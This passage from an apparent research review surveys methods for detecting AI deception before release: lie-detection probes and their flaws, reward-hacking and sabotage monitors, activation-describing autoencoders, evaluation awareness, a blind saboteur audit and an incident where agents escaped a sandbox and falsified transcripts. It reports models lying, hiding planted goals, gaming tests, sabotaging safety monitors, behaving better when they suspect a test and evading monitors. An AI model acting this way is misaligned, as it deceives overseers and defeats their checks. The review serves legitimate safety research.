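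In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe's score for a response is the average of its token scores, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary responses, instead of the 99th percentile of the responses' averages. With the threshold corrected, sensitivity on the role-play test fell to 73.2%.

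A threshold set from pooled tokens can come out too low if the high-scoring responses are short. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring about 0, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score 3, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is about 0. A threshold just above that flags both short responses, which is 2% of responses instead of the intended 1%.

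The probe's success also depends on the model. On the role-play test, Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.964, while Bajwa and Poesio's best probe, on an 8-billion-parameter model, had 0.706. They suggest that model size explains the gap. Cooney and colleagues tested an Apollo-style probe and three other detectors on about 30 open models prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. Capability doesn't depend only on size, though, and the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it passes) was 0.89 on Qwen3.5-4B and 0.84 on the much larger but older Llama-3.3-70B.

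It is less certain whether these probes detect an intention to deceive. Bajwa and Poesio steered their model by changing its activations along its deception directions. When they did this while the model judged whether a finished conversation was deceptive, its verdict moved towards yes. But the steered model's own replies were hardly more deceptive than its unsteered ones, as rated by another language model on a scale of 1 to 10. The directions may represent the idea that somebody is being deceptive, which a model also needs when it reads a story about a liar.

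### How the training instructions shape the probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied Apollo's recipe to see which choices matter. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and choices of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROCs, and no other choice accounted for more than 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on the range of options tested, and the Gemma comparison included only three layers. Even so, a builder who reuses an earlier paper's instructions would probably gain more from testing new ones than from searching for a better layer.

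Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. Apollo's original pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, which they chose on separate validation examples, raised it by 0.032. Using the best pair for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797.

The larger gain is somewhat optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner on the same data they used to score it. When they picked the winner on one half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. A builder would have to guess what kind of lie to expect and choose the pair accordingly. To test this, they generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat Apollo's pair on 12 of them but ranked among the top three probes on only eight.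 So a good guess helps, but less reliably than you would expect from the figure of 0.108.

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the general deception probe trained with Apollo's pair flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies scored it correctly. The researchers suggest that the first probe reacted to the mismatch between the answer and the role.

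Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the information needed to score well, but the probes trained on instruction pairs learned directions that missed much of it.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find better directions without using test data. They started from a probe trained on role-play with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.706 on one of two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. The method has four steps:

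1. Split the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which they vary most.
2. For each component, have a language model read the eight training texts that score highest and the eight that score lowest, and describe the contrast.
3. Have it rate how likely the contrast is to hold in other settings.
4. Train a new probe on the components with the best ratings, in this case 19.

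The AUROC rose to 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. When Yoo and Skapars chose components using labelled test data, they reached 0.929 and 0.832, which shows roughly how much more improvement was possible. The probe already scored 0.874 on the other insider-trading dataset, so there was little room for improvement there. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not transfer any better than the full activations, so a component's large weight in training is a poor guide to whether it will transfer. These results come from one small model and one training dataset.

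### Scores far below chance

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of lies told by open models for different reasons and about different things. Apollo-style probes did little better than guessing on much of it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested whether better training data, deeper layers or more complex probes would help. The table shows AUROCs for a linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The last column is for a probe that was trained on half of the same dataset and read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive.

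| What the lie is about | Layer at 20% depth | Layer at 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

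Probes on deeper layers did better on the first two kinds of lie and worse on the third. More complex probes did not consistently improve results, and neither did SAE features in a separate test on Gemma-2-27B. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, separately and together, and training on the mixture was never the best choice.

In the last row, the probe usually gave the honest reply a higher deception score than the lie, possibly because a model falsely denying dangerous knowledge produces an ordinary, cautious refusal, while an honest reply sounds like an offer to help with something harmful. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.87 on this dataset but would lower the 0.84 in the first row to 0.16. An auditor without labels could not tell which sign to use.

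Some of the labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the multiple-choice dataset for Llama-3.3-70B, and the checker disputed the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. If every dispute meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would score (0.66 + 0.87) / 2, or about 0.77. The checker makes mistakes, and a wrong answer key does not always make the label wrong. Still, a low score on this dataset could result from wrong labels as much as from a weak probe.

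*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training data can push a probe's score below chance, so such a score does not by itself show that the model has learned to hide the truth from probes. In the experiment, each prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model earns a reward for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

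A probe trained only on conversations with allies can fail on rivals, much as truth probes failed on negated statements. The true bit and the answer the model should give always match with allies, so the probe may learn either one, but they are always opposite with rivals. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on allies then scored 0.006 on rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

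Testing the first kind of probe on additional honest conversations doesn't reveal the problem. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Jayabahu's task is very simple. Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probes may just be detecting a copy of it. He doesn't claim to have explained anyone else's results. Still, researchers should include known lies in the training data before they conclude that a model has hidden what it knows.

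### What counts as deception

Chughtai, who had worked on Apollo's probes, later joined two colleagues at Google DeepMind in questioning how researchers test such probes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that progress depends mainly on finding examples that everyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They most want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This excludes mistakes and reflexes. For example, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes.

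One of their cases is a model that summarises loan applications. Its developers rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical terms, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. A researcher could try to distinguish the two by, for example, telling the model that no monitor will read the summary, since a habit would probably persist.

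Another difficulty is that role-play can be hard to distinguish from lying. In a prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and gaze. This counts as a lie under MASK, but the model may have been writing fiction on request. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job whoever wrote such prompts most likely had, it often answered AI safety researcher.

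Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, Gemini readily abandoned the characters from MASK when told to stop role-playing. If being told it was Qwen really changed Gemini's belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

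A high score on role-play therefore shows that a probe recognises lies a model tells while playing a character. The probe might also recognise a model lying for its own purposes, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can test this without examples of such lies. Labels taken from the chain of thought only partly solve this problem, because they miss lies that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning, which are the ones a probe would be most useful for detecting.

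### Models with a secret

Researchers can try to create reliable examples of deception by giving a model a belief and training it to deny that belief. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to hide. They trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models. Some were meant to treat every user as a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. Others were meant to make deliberate mistakes in mathematics or invent citations.

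To check that a model had adopted a belief, the researchers read its reasoning and gave it tasks that depended on the belief indirectly. For example, when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, a model with the gender secret wrote "allée", the form for a female speaker. On tasks like this, models built from one base model used the intended gender 60% of the time, and those built from the other did so 78% of the time.

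Probes did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy of the Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer fitted. A second probe, trained on the model's answers when asked whether it had lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed.

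In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results on seven of the same models. They avoided the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. For most of the 163,016 conversations in their training set, they took an existing exchange and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with a reply that was either true or false. The label follows from the conversation, so assigning it doesn't require knowing what a particular model believes. Some of their probes also combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

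At test time they ask the model whether it responded truthfully, fill in "Yes" and then "No", and use the difference between the two probe scores. They tested this on the seven models and on an eighth model of their own. In the false cases the model denied a goal that it had, and in the honest cases it denied goals that it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret. It was only 0.63 for the model trained to fail at mathematics, which may not have believed that it had this goal until it saw an example of its own behaviour. With such an example in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

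Most of this success may be due to the follow-up question rather than the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a method without a probe, which compared the probabilities that the model itself gave to an admission and a denial. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their largest probe.

The same probes detected lies that no researcher had planted. Models from Chinese developers sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model tested, the probes separated these false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The test included only answers that the language model acting as judge had rated clearly false or clearly true, so scores on ordinary answers would probably be lower.

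A test before release could miss the problem in their eighth model. When the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so when asked. With free users it behaves normally. A probe caught 94% of the false denials for business customers at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials for free users, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role with free users, doesn't believe it has the goal of promoting the company. An auditor who questioned it only in that role would get a reassuring result even though the probe was working properly. As with the sleeper agents, the probe gives a warning only when the problem is active.

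### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by cheating, for instance by editing the tests so that broken code passes. It is easier to label than a lie because a developer can check whether the test files changed, or run tests the agent has never seen, without knowing what the model believed. Smith and colleagues expect most reward hacking to be reflex rather than strategy, but they see it as a more practical target for detectors.

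Developers still need to check where the labels come from. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compares it with GPT-4o judging the finished output. The monitor was trained on activations from two versions of each model, one fine-tuned only on examples of cheating and the other on no cheating, then applied to versions fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% cheating. This tests the monitor on models it was not trained on, but the two training versions may differ in tone and style as well as in cheating. A monitor could learn to detect the fine-tuning without being able to distinguish cheating answers from honest ones. The developer should therefore also compare cheating and honest answers from the same model to the same task.

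Hollinsworth and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies as signs that probes can detect reward hacking in coding tasks. One is by Taufeeque and colleagues. The other, *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations During LLM Evaluations*, is by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, whose company sells interpretability tools. Training a model for reward can disrupt existing probes. Jayabahu notes that in the study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes' average AUROC outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after the models were trained with a reward for correct results and no penalty based on the probe's score. The models may have changed how they represent deception, or the probes may have been tracking something else from the start, as in Jayabahu's game.

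Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors more fully on sabotage, a related kind of misconduct. They gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden second task that the user had not asked for. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything outside the user's request and used a probe to score the two possible answers. In 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The difference was much larger when both thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless steps. On the agent built on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the first harmful action onward in sabotaged runs than a monitor using the large open model Kimi K3. The probes also cost far less to run than the text monitors.

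The probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena as the training data grew, up to the full set of about 153,000 conversations. Moustafa and colleagues found no benefit from mixing kinds of lie, but they used only 1,000 examples from their mixed dataset. Mixing may help only when there is enough data for each kind of lie.

The comparison is less favourable to probes than it looks. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used for the test, and a 1% false-alarm rate per step can add up to a much higher rate per run, as it did for the turns in *AgentDecept*. The text monitors were not given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, which contained the order to carry out the hidden task. The probe was not given that order either, but the agent had read it, so the activations could reflect it. A probe that only detected such an order would also have flagged the steps before the sabotage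 began, which counted as false alarms. This makes the shortcut less likely, but the agents were still following orders and had not decided to cheat on their own. A developer who wants to forecast cheating in deployment would need to repeat the test with agents that cheat without instructions, and give the text monitor everything the developer would be able to read.

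## Reading unspoken reasoning before a model is released

A trained probe can only find the behaviour that its builder labelled. The auditor of an unreleased model often has no labels and no specific suspicion, just a transcript in which the model did something odd. SAEs help somewhat because they learn features without anyone choosing them in advance, but people still have to work out what each feature means. More recently, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in plain English.

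### Putting an activation into words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method that Anthropic has used in audits of its own models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training repeats these steps:

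1. Run ordinary text through the model under study, take the activation h at one token and one layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token's embedding, and let the verbaliser write a description.
3. Give the description to the reconstructor, which returns an estimate of h.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and the estimate.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to make this error smaller. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that led to small errors.

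Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first, because they had never received an activation in place of an embedding. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, focusing on the information needed to predict the next words. They trained both halves of the NLA on these summaries before starting the loop.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

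FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The earlier example of customer complaints shows why this rewards informative descriptions. The six messages average (2, 2.5), and message A is (4, 1). If the verbaliser described A only as "a message from a customer", the reconstructor could do no better than return the average, giving a squared error of 6.25. If the verbaliser described A as an angry complaint and the reconstructor returned (3.6, 1.3), the squared error would fall to 0.25, so the description would explain 96% of A's squared distance from the average.

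The NLAs for Claude models had an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summary stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. Even at the end, between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations was missing from the text. The missing part could easily include signs of a rare but dangerous behaviour, since a small piece of the activation contributes little to the reconstruction error.

### Checking the descriptions

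Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. The two halves could in principle develop a code in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

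They also built five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. Results improved over training for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they can't show that an auditor learns anything from an NLA beyond what the text already contains.

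Editing a description can test whether its content affects what the model writes. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the activation at the line break. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

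A second experiment rules out the explanation that steering simply makes the model more likely to write the word used to make the direction, such as "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose its answer. The evidence comes from only one artificial prompt, on which the model's behaviour was brittle.

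### Where the descriptions invent detail

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Further training did not reduce these errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that reappeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

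These patterns come from claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a trap", and there is nothing to check those against. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something from the activation that the model under study never inferred. It might also describe deception because the text is about a liar, an error that some deception probes seem to make.

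NLAs are also slow. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens of output. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. An auditor would use an NLA to form a hypothesis from a few passages, then train a probe to test it on many runs.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

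Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one transcript, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the switch and hardly ever named any other foreign language.

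This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for training examples that could have taught it this, and found prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. It would have been hard to discover this guessing with a probe, because nobody would have thought to label texts by whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

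The finding is weaker as evidence that the descriptions predict switching, because all five transcripts ended in a switch. To calculate a false-positive rate, we would also need to know how often the descriptions name a foreign language in conversations where the model stays in English.

In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the tool's result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, also showed that the earlier answer contributed more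 than the tool's result. The references to deception can help explain the misreporting, but they appeared too late to predict it.

The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a more worrying example. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the written output never mentioned.

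### A model with a planted motive

A real audit can't show how many problems an NLA misses, because nobody has a full list of the model's problems. A model with a planted problem makes a better test. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) introduced a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this model built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 errors shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal this. An automated auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to find the root cause, that the model was knowingly exploiting documented errors.

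The auditor could succeed with only an NLA and the ability to chat with the model, whereas auditors in earlier work had needed access to the training data. Typically, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions, and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias. SAEs trained on the same general data did not reliably help.

The auditor had some help it would not get with an unfamiliar model. The researchers placed the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. They also changed the grading rules from the earlier work to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

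The NLA helped the auditor find what connected the odd behaviours, but did not help it find many more of them. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit. Developers have their own training data, so NLAs may be most useful to outside auditors who lack that data, provided the developer gives them access to activations.

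### Activation oracles and the J-lens

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. In December 2025, Anthropic described how to train one on three kinds of task: answering questions about a model given hidden instructions, such as to act like a pirate; answering yes-or-no questions about a text; and predicting the words before or after the token the activation came from. An auditor can then insert an activation into the oracle's prompt and ask, for example, "What is the secret word?"

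The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, even though they had been trained only on the original models, not on the versions fine-tuned to have secrets. On the fourth, ordinary prompting was enough to reveal the model's secret.

An oracle will miss anything that the auditor doesn't think to ask about. It may also report inferences of its own as if they were the model's. Suppose a model represents several facts about a user, but not that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine those facts and report that the model represents the user as Irish. The question can also prompt a guess, which is less of a risk with an NLA because auditors don't ask it specific questions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and one oracle confidently invented a reason for an answer about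 electronic locks.

Lenses are simpler. The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In July, Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability tools, added the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in an output responds to a small change in each number of the input. The table presumably lets the lens account for what later layers would do to the activation. A list of tokens such as "test" and "fake" can point an auditor to a passage, but the auditor can't tell from the list whether the model suspects a test or is reading about one.

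All of these methods may miss information that a model cannot put into words. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude can describe and reason with a small set of its representations, beneath which there is a much larger volume of automatic processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model might be unable to verbalize some safety-relevant information, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor. A probe does not depend on the model verbalizing information, as the sleeper-agent experiments showed.

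### Signs that a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness matters more for forecasting than any single finding from these audits. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, its test results will be better than its behaviour in deployment. In 2025, Apollo Research compared this to people changing their behaviour when they know a researcher is watching.

Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, most often when the scenario was strange. Removing such remarks from the training data doesn't necessarily stop them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes a training run that left out every example with such a remark, and the remarks still became more frequent.

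Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions of being tested that Opus 4.6 did not state. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether any description referred to a test. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning in the example they give never mentioned a test, but the description for one token referred to the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

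Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected anything, so they checked whether the measure changed when it should:

- It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work at Anthropic, and both of these turned out to be about designing evaluations.
- Steering the model towards a direction for being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the measure.
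- Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise.

This is good evidence that NLAs pick up unstated suspicion, but the percentages are unreliable. Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may be no different from ordinary work. The measure can also come out too low. If a suspicion shows in only 1% of a response's tokens, a sample of 50 tokens has a 39% chance of including any of them. In the blackmail scenario, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. Sampling explains only part of that gap, because even the tokens next to an open remark often had descriptions with no sign of suspicion.

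An auditor could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, much as Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models whether they had lied. But the question may make the model notice clues it had missed, and the model may not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might pass the same checks as an NLA, and a probe would take far less compute to run.

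### How suspicion distorts a forecast

Anthropic now reports a score of this kind for new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. An investigator uses interpretability tools to go through each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

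cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this, a reader can't correct the test results. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may even misbehave more than it would in real use.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one case without using activations. In a programming task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single environment, and the added sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

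Suppose these figures held generally, and a model cheats in 34% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 7% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of test runs, the measured rate will be 0.43 × 7% + 0.57 × 34%, or 22%. If it suspects a test in 90% of them, the measured rate will be 10%. In both cases, the model would cheat in 34% of runs in deployment if it suspected nothing there. Reading the activations tells the developer how often the model suspects a test, but to calculate the 34%, the developer also needs to know how much suspicion reduces cheating.

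A probe trained to predict cheating can also learn to detect the absence of suspicion instead. With the same figures, if the model suspects a test in half of the test runs, 83% of the cheating runs involve no suspicion, compared with 42% of the honest ones. A probe that detected only the absence of suspicion would predict cheating with an AUROC of 0.71 in these tests, but 0.5 in deployment, where no run involves suspicion. The auditor should therefore check the AUROC separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion.

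### Suppressing the suspicion

Models are more likely to suspect a test in strange scenarios, which may also change behaviour for other reasons, so comparing runs with and without suspicion doesn't isolate its effect. Steering avoids this problem by changing the suspicion while keeping the scenario the same. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic subtracted the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then steered the model away from the resulting direction at every layer.

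The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes similar experiments, in which suppressing the model's representations of being tested led to a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour in some cases. Part of that model's good behaviour in tests therefore depended on those representations. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalysed transcripts from nine alignment evaluations at different steering strengths. In six, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested even without suppression. In the other three, stronger suppression steadily reduced both stated and unstated awareness. The researchers do not report how suppression affected misbehaviour.

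An increase in misbehaviour after suppressing the direction that represents being tested is hard to interpret, because that direction may overlap with one for danger or trickery. A developer should therefore compare the rate of misbehaviour at each steering strength with the rate when steering along random directions, and check that the steered model behaves normally on harmless tasks. The absence of an increase is reassuring only if the steering removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, which an NLA or a separate probe could check.

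### A blind test with three saboteurs

In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its audits would catch a model working against the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to hide the sabotage. Two other versions were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 audit transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs without knowing how each had been trained.

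He identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model a probability below 50%. In one transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model made the monitor's lists of warning signs return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem.

Treutlein and colleagues report evidence from the models' actions and written reasoning. They don't mention using activations, so their result supports reading transcripts carefully, not using probes or NLAs. The automated agent working alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was hard to see in the overall summaries and average scores, which also covered many milder problems. An auditor who averages probe scores over thousands of runs could miss a rare saboteur in the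 same way.

Catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and these were easy cases. In another transcript, a model received an unauthorised order to deploy an AI system. It wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and that if this was a test, refusing would win it trust and more freedom later. It then refused. The refusal alone would have looked like good behaviour. If a model reasoned this way without writing it down, an auditor would need the activations to detect it, and Treutlein and colleagues leave testing this for future work.

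The UK AI Security Institute runs similar tests as an outside evaluator. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. They tested three Claude models and GPT-5, and measured how well the models could tell tests from deployment. They had the full chain of thought for the Claude models but not for GPT-5, so outside testers can't always read even a model's written reasoning. The institute later used an expanded version of the simulations on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release.

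### Explaining an incident afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published investigations. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. The agents had looked into ways of altering their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful, small-scale falsification.

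By Henry's count, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's uses the word "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators also couldn't run the main model. Nobody can recompute a model's activations without the model, and recomputing them from a falsified transcript would give the activations for the false text. A developer who wants evidence from activations after an incident has to keep the model and an untampered record of its inputs, or store the activations as the model runs.

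Henry may be right that the model seemed unreadable because nobody read it, but the incident doesn't show that reading it would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

Explaining an incident afterwards, even convincingly, is different from forecasting it. An investigator knows what happened and can search every token for a description that fits. If an NLA mentioned deception by accident at one token in a thousand, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would contain about ten such mentions, and after a break-in they would look like evidence of a plan. A forecaster has to decide beforehand which descriptions count as a warning, and accept false alarms from transcripts in which nothing goes wrong. An explanation can still lead to a forecast if the investigator turns it into a rule and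 tests it on new runs.

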